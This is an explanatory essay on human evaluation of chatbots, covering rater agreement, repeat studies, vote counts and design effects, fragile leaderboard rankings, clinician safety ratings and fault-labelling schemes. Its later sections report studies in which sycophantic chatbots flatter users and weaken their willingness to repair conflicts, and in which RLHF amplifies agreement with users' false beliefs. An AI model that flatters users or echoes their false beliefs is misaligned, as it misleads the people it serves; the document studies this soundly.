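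Agreement is still worth measuring, because the same win rate can have different causes. A 60% win rate for A could mean that raters split 60–40 on every prompt, as in the example above, or that everyone prefers A on 60% of the prompts and B on the other 40%. In the second case kappa is 1, and a company might do best to use the two models for different requests. One vote per prompt can't distinguish the two cases.

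Public arenas have this problem because each contest normally gets a single vote. In Han and Kim's data, three LLM judges from different companies all disagreed with the visitor's choice in 15.8% of the contests where each judge picked a winner. If their disagreements with visitors had been independent, the rate would have been 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, or some visitors may have picked the worse reply. Han and Kim acknowledge that one human vote per contest isn't enough to tell which. Second votes on even a small random sample of contests would help.

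### Running the same study twice

Ji and colleagues tested repeatability by running a whole study twice. They used ten chatbots, made from five early models, each with and without a persona (about five sentences describing an invented personality). Each worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk talked live with six of the chatbots, one at a time, on topics the worker chose, and wrote at least ten messages to each.

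After each conversation, the worker rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed with seven statements, such as that the chatbot was fun or that it kept repeating itself. The researchers reversed the scores for the two negative statements and averaged all seven. Workers rated each model on its own, so the results may not apply directly to side-by-side choices.

To correct for harsh and generous scorers, the researchers standardised each worker's scores:

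z = (score − worker's mean) / worker's standard deviation

Standardising converts both a harsh worker's scores of 20, 30 and 40 and a generous worker's scores of 50, 70 and 90 to −1, 0 and 1. But each worker rated only five of the ten chatbots, so a high mean could reflect better chatbots rather than generosity, and standardising removes it either way. Random assignment keeps this from favouring a particular chatbot. Riley and colleagues only weakly recommend standardising, because it helped most in studies that had other design problems.

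The sixth chatbot was included to catch careless workers. It ignored what the worker had written, picked a random reply from a collection of dialogues and replaced some of the words with words from another dialogue. When one user said they didn't like travelling, it answered "I teach meet you, sorryy elementary school." The researchers tested whether each worker had scored this chatbot significantly lower than the others, and discarded the ratings of anyone who hadn't.

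In the first run, 173 of 249 workers passed (69.5%), and in the second, 139 of 248 did (56.0%). A difference this large is unlikely to arise by chance, so the second run probably drew less careful workers. Even so, the workers who passed gave the ten chatbots very similar average scores in both runs, with a correlation of 0.969. For the individual statements, the correlation was between 0.90 and 0.96, except for how robotic the chatbot seemed, where it was 0.65.

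Ji and colleagues ran the study a third time with prescribed topics, telling workers to talk about a sentence from a persona, such as a hobby, instead of choosing their own subject. The scores correlated at 0.984 with those from the first run, so prescribing topics made no more difference than repeating the study. This correlation is slightly higher than the one between the first two runs, but a correlation over ten chatbots can easily vary by that much, so it doesn't show that prescribed topics are more reliable.

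| Chatbot | First run | Second run | Prescribed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Poly-encoder | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Bi-encoder with persona | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Memory network | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Memory network with persona | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Poly-encoder with persona | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.14 |
| Sequence-to-sequence with persona | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.27 |
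| LSTM with persona | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| LSTM | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.24 |

The version without a persona scored higher in 13 of the 15 comparisons across the three runs, though the researchers had expected personas to help.

### Why 0.969 may not carry over to close models

Much of the high correlation comes from the wide gap between the six best chatbots and the four worst, which any reasonable study would find. Among the six best alone, the correlation falls to about 0.82 between the first two runs and about 0.92 between the first run and the one with prescribed topics. The last three chatbots, whose scores were nearly equal, finished in reverse order in the second run. Of the 45 pairs of chatbots, 6 changed order, and 82% of the significance tests led to the same conclusion in both runs.

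A simple formula shows how much the spread matters. If the chatbots' true scores have a standard deviation of T and each run adds a random error with a standard deviation of E, the expected correlation between two runs is about

T² / (T² + E²)

In Ji and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of the true scores (T) is roughly 0.28 and that of the error (E) is roughly 0.05, which gives a correlation of 0.97. If the same method, with the same error, compared ten chatbots whose true scores had a standard deviation of only 0.10, the expected correlation would be 0.80. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it would be 0.50. The best current models are often close, so a company that used this method to compare them should expect a correlation below 0.97.

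Riley and colleagues noticed that correlations depended mostly on the easily separated systems, and proposed a stricter measure, the stable ranking probability. They take every significant difference in one study and check whether a second study puts those systems in the same order. The second study counts as a success only if it matches on all of them. The stable ranking probability is the share of successes over many pairs of studies. Developers want to know whether a significant difference between two systems would hold if the study were repeated, and this measure reflects that better than correlation does. But matching on most pairs still counts as a failure, so the probability tends to be lower when there are more systems to compare.

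### Screening raters

Careless raters make real differences look smaller. Suppose model A truly wins 60% of careful votes, and 30% of raters click at random. A's expected win rate falls to

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57%

The right model is still ahead, but the study needs about twice as many votes to show it.

A common check is to include one conversation known to be excellent and see whether the worker scores it highly. A worker who gives everything a high score passes that check but is caught by Ji and colleagues' trap. Their rule also doesn't require workers to agree with each other, so it keeps people with unusual tastes as long as they can recognise nonsense. But recognising nonsense is easy, so a rater could pass and still only skim two long, competent answers.

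*IHBench* (2026), a test of how voice assistants recover from interruptions, instead compares each rater with the majority of the others. This can catch people who pay just enough attention to avoid obvious traps, but it can also remove a thoughtful rater with a minority view. The comparison can miss many careless raters when each person judges few items, as in that study, where about 30 raters judged roughly 20 each. If a careful rater matches the majority 80% of the time, someone clicking at random between two options would fail the test only about 41% of the time, after a correction for testing 30 people.

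Researchers should choose the rule for excluding raters before they see which model won. Lee and colleagues investigated a surprising result, BlenderBot's narrow loss to a much simpler chatbot. They found 54 votes for clearly worse replies, all from seven of their roughly 1,000 raters. Those seven tended to disagree with the other raters and may well have been guessing. But if researchers look for bad raters only when a result surprises them, they will mostly remove votes against the model they expected to win.

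### How many votes a study needs

The closer two models are, the more votes it takes to tell them apart. With independent votes and no ties, the number needed is about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

where p is the true win rate. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a true win rate of 55%, this gives about 780 votes. Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number.

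| True win rate | Rating gap | Independent votes needed | Votes needed with ten per prompt, correlated at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 points | 195 | 540 |
| 55% | 35 points | 780 | 2,200 |
| 52% | 14 points | 4,900 | 13,700 |
| 51% | 7 points | 19,600 | 54,900 |

The last column is higher because votes on the same prompt are not independent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains the standard correction from survey research, the design effect:

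design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

Here B is the number of votes per prompt and ρ is the correlation between votes on the same prompt. With ten votes per prompt correlated at 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 9, or 2.8. The study therefore needs 2.8 times as many votes as it would if votes were independent, or about 2,200 votes on 220 prompts, to detect a true win rate of 55%. Treating the votes as independent would give a confidence interval that is too narrow, because the correct interval is √2.8, or about 1.7, times as wide.

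For a choice between two options, Fleiss' kappa nearly equals ρ, so extra votes on the same prompt are less useful when agreement is high. With a kappa of 0.428 and three votes per pair, Lv and colleagues' design effect would be about 1.86, and their roughly 17,000 votes would provide about as much evidence as 9,100 independent ones.

However many people vote on one prompt, their votes never provide more information than 1/ρ independent votes, where ρ is the correlation between votes on that prompt. If ρ is 0.2, the limit is five. The limit is much lower when researchers ask a language model the same question repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 on one test, so ten ratings from a model provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

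The cheapest number of votes per prompt depends on what a new prompt costs. Riley and colleagues recommend one rating per item, which leaves more of the budget for new items, but they warn that this may not hold for other tasks. Suppose that each new conversation costs $4 to collect, each vote costs $1 and ρ is 0.2. The equivalent of one independent vote then costs $5 with one vote per conversation, $3.20 with four and $3.92 with ten. When prompts are nearly free, as in most single-reply comparisons, one vote per prompt is best.

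Votes from the same person are also correlated. If ten people cast 78 votes each, and the correlation ρ between one person's votes is only 0.05, the design effect is 4.85. The 780 votes are then equivalent to about 160 independent votes, too few to reliably detect even a true win rate of 60%. This is a good reason to limit the number of votes per rater, as ACUTE-Eval does.

Fewer votes may be enough when the models are far apart and the aim is only to find out which is better. Han and Kim studied 23 pairs of models whose Arena votes had split at least 60–40. They repeatedly drew small samples of the votes and checked whether each sample had the same winner as the full set. For 15 of the pairs, samples of 25 votes matched the full set's winner at least 95% of the time. Seven pairs needed 50 votes and one needed 100. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they treat the winner in the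 full set as the true winner.

### When a test finds no difference

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two models are equal. Lee (2026) makes this point in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* with data from Chatbot Arena, where 17.6% of model pairs with at least 200 decided votes had win rates within 10 points of an even split. Many of these pairs would need hundreds more votes before a test could reliably tell the two models apart.

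Lee suggests running a pilot with 30 to 100 votes to estimate how many the full study will need. For 90% power, the estimate is about 2.63/δ², where δ is how far the win rate is from 50%. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, so the full study needs about 731. But 50 votes give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The true win rate could be 70%, which would take only 66 votes to detect, or the models could be equal. It is safer to decide beforehand what difference would matter to users and calculate the number of votes from that.

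Researchers who want to show that two models are about equal also need a large study. If 100 votes split evenly, the true win rate could be from about 40% to 60%. An even split of about 1,070 independent votes would narrow this range to between 47% and 53%. A developer could then say that the true win rate is probably within 3 percentage points of 50%, which is more useful than saying that the test found no difference.

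### Removing a handful of votes

A few votes can determine which model ranks first on a leaderboard, even when tens of thousands have been cast. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes whose removal would put a different model first.

Testing the effect of removing every set of votes would take far too long, so they used a shortcut. They fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to all the votes and found the models closest to swapping places. They then estimated how much the gap between two models would change without each vote, removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and recalculated all the ratings to confirm that the order had changed. Every reversal they report is therefore real, but the shortcut can miss smaller sets of votes whose removal would also reverse the order.

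| Data | Who judged | Removals that changed first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
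| MT-bench (80 curated questions) | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench (80 curated questions) | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, the two models that swapped places were versions of GPT-4. In the two decisive votes, one of them lost to much weaker models, once on a question about Python and once on a request for programming projects to put on a CV. Such upsets strongly affect Bradley–Terry ratings. If a model has a 95% chance of winning a contest, a loss pulls its rating down 19 times as strongly as a win pushes it up.

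This mostly reflects how close the two models were. If one model leads another by 1,001 votes to 999, removing three of its wins puts the other ahead, but a two-vote lead is too small to trust. Huang, Shen and colleagues also removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, and the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. Removing 1% of the votes at random typically shifts a rating gap by about a tenth of its standard error, so a lead lost in 23 of 100 trials is only about 0.07 standard errors, whereas a statistically significant lead would be about two. On the other platforms, the leader stayed first in every trial.

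The number of contests that must be removed to change the leader depends heavily on the gap to the nearest rival. When the researchers deleted every contest involving the second-placed model, it took 38 removals instead of two. When they deleted the models in second to fifth place, it took 63. A ranking of 50 professional basketball teams was similarly sensitive, as removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

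Leaderboards can avoid false precision by giving models a shared rank when their confidence intervals overlap. This made Chatbot Arena's top group less fragile, but removing 29 votes still changed which models were in it. Any cut-off creates borderline cases, so a few votes can move a model in or out of the group if its interval barely overlaps the leader's.

MT-bench was much more stable, which Huang, Shen and colleagues think may be due to its expert raters and carefully written questions. But it compared only six models, and larger gaps between them could explain the result just as well. Separating these explanations would require expert and public votes on the same models.

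GPT-5.1 preferred the other reply in both decisive votes, but the voters may have had reasons that don't appear in the text, so the study doesn't show that the votes were wrong. It also doesn't show that a weak model could easily reach first place. Other researchers have found that relatively few fraudulent votes can change a public ranking.

The method is useful for finding votes that operators should inspect. It works even when votes aren't independent, whereas ordinary confidence intervals usually assume they are. But deleting a vote just because it decides which model comes first would be cherry-picking.

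## Whether the preferred model is the better one

A ranking based on a million votes can be reproducible and still be wrong about which model is better. It is valid only if the score measures the quality that people take it to measure. If raters like confident answers, for example, a model can rank higher because it sounds confident, and collecting more votes will not correct this.

Getting from "people preferred model A" to "model A is better" takes three premises:

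1. Raters can detect the quality in question.
2. They give it as much weight as users would, or should.
3. The prompts and raters resemble the model's actual use.

The preferred model is the better one if the sample is representative and raters can see errors and care about them. Researchers can partly correct for an unrepresentative sample by weighting the votes, but weighting doesn't help if raters can't see an error or don't care about it.

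### Errors that raters miss

Ordinary chats seldom test a model's safety, which may be why Petrova and colleagues found so many ties on trust, ethics and safety. Factual errors are a harder problem because they are visible in the chat but look like correct statements.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how much such errors affect ratings. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers scored each reply from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked, and another group marked which of ten kinds of error it contained. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less.

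People might have noticed the factual errors and forgiven them, or missed them. A second experiment helps to tell which. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the models write either cautiously or with authority, and checked a sample of the replies themselves. The table gives the share of replies with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style of reply | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
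|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' error counts put the styles in the opposite order from the researchers' counts. Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative replies, where the researchers found the most. The cautious replies tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

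The researchers checked only about 60 replies in each style, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could easily be chance. The crowdworkers' shortfall was 5 percentage points for cautious replies and 22 for authoritative ones. The difference between these shortfalls is a little over two standard errors, so tone probably affected what the crowdworkers noticed, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers also knew their hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their checks aren't strictly unbiased.

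Raters who miss errors can prefer the worse model. Suppose that model A makes an error in 5% of its replies and model B in 25%. If the rater notices an error in only one reply, they choose the other. Otherwise they choose by style, and prefer B 55% of the time. Raters who notice every error choose A in 56% of comparisons. Raters who notice one error in five choose A in only 47%, so B wins although it makes five times as many errors.

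One answer to this objection is to hire better raters and give them more time. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to look facts up, but paid them £0.60 to check a pair of replies. At the median pay of just over £13 an hour, that is less than three minutes for both. An expert may not need to look anything up. On *MedArena*, a comparison site for clinicians (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one voter rejected an answer because it described a structure that wasn't in an image of brain tissue. It is much more plausible that skilled raters will detect errors of this kind, but their skill helps less with advice whose effects appear months later.

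### Do clinicians prefer unsafe answers?

A rater may notice an error in a reply and still choose that reply for another reason. To study this, researchers need a record of both what raters noticed and how they voted. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected both from more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. The 9,236 prompts ranged from short questions to long patient histories, and some included images such as ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity).

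In a study by Elhassan and colleagues, clinicians picked the better of two anonymous answers and scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness. A score of −1 or lower meant a clinically meaningful failure, such as misleading or dangerous advice. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average harmlessness score but came second to last in preference. The researchers conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety and describe a negative association between the two.

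The paper's evidence for a negative association is inconsistent. A chart of preference against harmlessness failures gives a correlation of −0.61. If preference here means strength of preference, preferred models failed less often, which would contradict the title; if it means rank number, where 1 is best, they failed more often. The paper's preference ratings and failure rates for twelve models are almost uncorrelated, at about −0.06. When the researchers separated short answers from long ones, the correlation between preference and accuracy was 0.62 for short answers and 0.01 for long ones. For harmlessness, it was 0.25 for short answers and −0.14 for long ones. With twelve models, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.6 in either direction.

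The models also answered different cases, as the researchers acknowledge. Clinicians found a failure of accuracy or harmlessness in 89.9% of answers about ECGs but in only 3.6% of those about reproductive health, and only models that can process images received the ECGs. A model could therefore win more often than another and still fail more often, even if clinicians always chose the safer answer. Suppose that model A gets only ECGs and fails on 80% of them, while its opponent fails on 90%. Model B gets only questions about reproductive health and fails on 5%, while its opponent fails on 2%. Leaving out ties, A would win most of its comparisons and B would lose most of its own, although A fails 16 times as often as B.

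The individual votes are better evidence because each compares two answers to the same case. In about 5,200 comparisons, the same clinician had also scored both answers. The chosen answer had the higher harmlessness score in 54% of these comparisons, the same score in 42% and a lower one in 4%. When the two scores differed, clinicians chose the higher-scoring answer 93% of the time for harmlessness and 97% of the time for accuracy.

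These votes are hard to reconcile with the claim that clinicians reward unsafe answers. But the scores may not be independent of the votes, because a clinician who liked an answer may have scored it generously on everything. Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect when they showed crowdworkers replies paired with the wrong prompts. The crowdworkers marked these replies as factually wrong more often, although they were supposed to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

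Elhassan and colleagues also estimated that accuracy and harmlessness predicted the votes almost as well as length, clarity and completeness did, with a fit of 0.55 versus 0.59, where 1 is perfect. They call the last three "surface" features, although an incomplete answer can endanger a patient.

The study does support the narrower conclusion that a high preference rating doesn't show how often a model gives dangerous advice. A hospital would want to know that a model failed on harmlessness in 18% of its ratings, even if every competitor did worse, and it couldn't learn this from any number of pairwise votes.

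### Noticing an error and caring about it

By November 2025, 357 clinicians had submitted 1,571 preferences to *MedArena*, with written reasons for 153 of them. Wu and colleagues used a language model to sort the reasons into categories. About a third concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy, which might suggest that clinicians care more about detail than accuracy.

But people tend to explain a choice by what differed between the options. Someone choosing between two cars with good brakes probably won't mention the brakes. If both answers were usually correct, detail would often decide the vote even among clinicians who put accuracy first. Researchers could measure directly how clinicians weigh accuracy against detail by pairing a short correct answer with a detailed one that contains a known error, and varying how serious the error is.

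*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that people can like a reply that serves them badly. It reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read about a conflict in which an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed the user's behaviour or agreed with the community. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot over eight rounds.

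In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. But they became more convinced that they, or the user in the story, had been right. The increase was 2.0 points on a seven-point scale after reading the story and 1.0 point after the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second. A developer who looked only at the quality ratings would have picked the sycophantic version.

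A defender of preference could fairly object that an apology isn't always the right outcome. The researchers had an outside judgement of who was wrong in the written stories, but not in the participants' own conflicts. Participants also reported what they intended to do, and the study didn't check whether they did it. Each participant saw only one kind of reply. Someone who read a flattering reply next to a frank one might recognise the flattery, so a side-by-side comparison could give a different result.

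### Where preference is the right measure

For some qualities, being preferred is nearly the same as being better. If a company wants to know which of two chatbots is more enjoyable to talk to, the people who will use it are the best judges. A joke that none of them find funny isn't a good joke for them, whatever an expert in comedy thinks. The same is largely true of tone. The company still has to ask the right people, after a long enough conversation, but it doesn't need a separate standard to check their answers against.

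Readers know whether an explanation felt clear, but they may have misunderstood it without noticing. Asking them a few questions about its content would show whether they had.

A single vote also lets people balance several qualities. A formula that combines accuracy, warmth and brevity needs a weight for each, and the researcher's weights may match what users want less closely than the users' own choices do. A critic who says that raters weigh these qualities wrongly therefore needs an independent standard. Accuracy usually has one, since a drug dose is either right or wrong. It is much harder to say how friendly a chatbot should be without asking people what they like.

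### Two labels for each reply

When an overall preference isn't enough, researchers can ask raters narrower questions instead. The Meena paper, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, used two. Raters first decide whether a reply makes sense in context, which rules out replies that are confusing, illogical or factually wrong. If it makes sense, they decide whether it is specific. When someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" is not specific because it would fit dozens of other conversations, but a remark about Roger Federer is specific. The model's score is the average of the percentage of sensible replies and the percentage of specific ones.

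To show why both labels are necessary, the researchers built a trivial chatbot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters labelled 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% of DialoGPT's, but none of its replies specific, against 39% of DialoGPT's. The average of the two labels was 35% for the trivial chatbot and 51% for DialoGPT, which correctly ranked DialoGPT higher. People scored 86% on the same measure, and Meena scored 79%.

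Across several chatbots, the scores closely followed a separate judgement of how human-like the replies were. This supports using the labels to measure human-likeness, but a human-like reply isn't necessarily helpful. Weighting sensibleness and specificity equally is also a choice. A model with 90% sensible and 40% specific replies scores the same as one with 65% of each, although the second gives nonsensical replies more than three times as often.

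Workers disagreed about these labels too. They agreed on 76% of labels for sense and 66% for specificity, which correspond to Krippendorff's alphas of 0.42 and 0.30. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, much as kappa does. The researchers collected five judgements on each of 1,477 replies, or about 7,400 per model. In live chats, they needed at least 700 labelled replies from 100 conversations.

### Labels for specific faults

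*Don't Forget Your ABC's* introduced ABC-Eval, in which raters mark each of a chatbot's replies with 16 yes-or-no labels for behaviors such as contradicting itself, ignoring the user, getting a fact wrong and showing empathy. Developers can use the resulting rates, such as the share of replies that ignore the user, to see what to fix. They can also compare a rate with a target without involving another model.

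Raters in an early trial found it too hard to keep many labels in mind, so the researchers split the labels into eight tasks of one to four. Before starting a task, a rater labelled three practice conversations and saw an explanation of every mistake. Those who made too many mistakes on the third conversation couldn't continue.

The researchers tested the method on 400 conversations between students and four chatbots. Raters agreed more on most of these labels than on Likert ratings or side-by-side choices. The labels also better predicted how good the students found the conversations. Common-sense mistakes, which occurred in about 15% to 20% of replies, were among the strongest predictors. Factual errors were a poor predictor. The students may not have noticed them, but some of the chatbots also made few, which would make a relationship harder to detect.

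With 32 conversations per chatbot, the labels for factual errors differed significantly in all six pairings of the four chatbots, and the labels for self-contradiction differed significantly in five. No side-by-side question showed a significant difference in more than two pairings. Some of this advantage may arise because each conversation contained about 15 replies from the chatbot, and a test that treats them as independent will find too many differences. A label can also reliably separate two chatbots on something that users don't care about.

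The main drawback is cost. The table gives the median time to judge one conversation (or one pair, for side-by-side choices) and the estimated cost of judging all 400 conversations at $20 an hour.

| Method | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side choice on eight qualities | 4.4 | $290 |
| One Likert rating per conversation on eight qualities | 2.8 | $374 |
| ABC-Eval, recommended labels only | 15.2 | $2,023 |
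| Likert rating of every reply on eight qualities | 19.9 | $2,658 |
| ABC-Eval, all 16 labels | 25.6 | $3,414 |

The recommended labels cost about seven times as much as side-by-side choices. Most workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk failed the training and too few students took part, so the researchers used professional annotators. They recommend a single Likert rating per conversation to measure overall quality, and adding the labels to find particular strengths and weaknesses.

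Other researchers can reuse the labels instead of collecting their own. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) used 1,634 of the labelled replies to test whether language models can find the same faults automatically.

### Ratings by criterion

Labels work well for faults that are either present or absent, but completeness and conciseness are matters of degree. *HELM Instruct*, a Stanford study by Zhang, Mai and colleagues, therefore used scores from 1 to 5. For each reply, raters answered separate multiple-choice questions about its helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. Each answer option had a written description and a fixed score.

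The researchers wanted scores that show whether a model answers 90% of a typical question or 40%, which a win rate can't show. They compared four models from 2023, with two groups of human raters and two LLM judges. GPT-4 came first most often overall, but Anthropic's Claude v1.3 had the best average scores for understandability and harmlessness. A single win rate would not have shown this, or that most models were close to the maximum for understandability and had more room to improve on helpfulness and conciseness.

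A score still depends on who gives it. On individual replies, correlations between pairs of rater groups, counting LLM judges as groups, ranged from 0.48 to 0.72. Scores can also drift as raters' standards change. Zhang and colleagues ask how anyone could use a relative rating to tell how often a model invents facts, but accuracy isn't one of their five criteria. Adding it would help only if raters could recognise false statements.

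Two sets of ratings for one reply cost $0.76 before platform fees, so rating 200 replies would cost $152 per model. That is about 20 times what Sedoc and Ungar paid to compare two models on the same number of prompts, though the gap narrows when comparing many models.

### Checking facts and measuring outcomes

Fact-checking addresses the detection problem. The checker picks out the claims in a reply, looks each one up and records whether it is true, without deciding which reply is nicer to read. When Hosking and colleagues checked replies in the normal style themselves, they found factual errors in almost five times as many as the crowdworkers had marked. The crowdworkers' error checks were not thorough enough, even though they cost twice as much per pair as overall scores. Careful checking costs more, about $5 per pair in Mikhailov and colleagues' study.

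Asking people to look for errors can also improve their overall judgement. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, crowdworkers who marked errors also gave an overall score, and their scores reflected the errors more closely than those of people who hadn't looked for any. This change is easy to make, but it moves the ratings away from what an ordinary user would notice, so researchers have to decide whether they want scores that reflect errors or scores that reflect ordinary users' impressions.

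Some replies contain no false statement and still lead to a bad result, so researchers may have to measure what happens to the user. They can randomly assign people to one of two models, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Cheng and colleagues' experiments used this design to measure people's willingness to repair a conflict. For a chatbot that helps with tax forms, researchers could measure the share of forms without mistakes.

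Measuring outcomes takes many people. Suppose that 60% of people complete a tax form correctly with model A and 55% with model B. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,530 people in each group, or 3,060 in total. That is about four times the number of votes needed to detect a true win rate of 55%. Researchers also have to choose the right outcome, because a correctly completed form is little evidence that the person understood it or would want to use the model again.

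For most developers, the practical approach is probably to collect cheap preference votes on all responses and check facts or outcomes in a smaller random sample. They can then see whether the model that wins the votes also does better on the checks.

### When votes become training data

Companies also use pairwise votes to train chatbots, so a bias in the votes can change how a chatbot behaves. They first train a reward model, a program that scores each reply to predict which of two replies people will prefer, often with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

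Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when a user states a false belief and raters tend to prefer replies that agree with it. Suppose that raters choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one 60% of the time, and that all the replies of each kind are equally good. In the idealised case where the reward model fits the votes perfectly, training changes the chatbot's odds of agreeing as follows:

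new odds = old odds × (0.6/0.4)^β

where β is the strength of the training. If the chatbot agreed with the false belief 30% of the time before training, it agrees 39% of the time when β is 1 and 76% when β is 5. A modest bias among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the chatbot.

A majority for agreement doesn't always have this effect, because the reward depends on the average log-odds and not on the average share of votes. Suppose that raters slightly prefer the agreeing reply in 90% of pairs, by 60% to 40%, but reject it by 99% to 1% in the other 10%, where agreeing would be dangerous. The average log-odds are

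0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09

so correcting replies get a slightly higher average reward, and weak training makes the chatbot agree a little less often.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous one. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then generated several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they generated more replies, the reply they kept agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less often on the rest. Optimising a reward can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy. The experiment didn't measure the original votes, so it doesn't show how much of the reward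 models' bias came from human raters.

Training may reward an assertive tone in the same way. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning on human preferences increased assertiveness more than quality. The two models also differed in many other ways, so this training may not be the cause.

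Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because that person may hold the false belief expressed in the prompt. Public arenas and live chats collect votes this way. Researchers could test this conjecture by having a second group judge the same replies and comparing the models trained on each set of votes.
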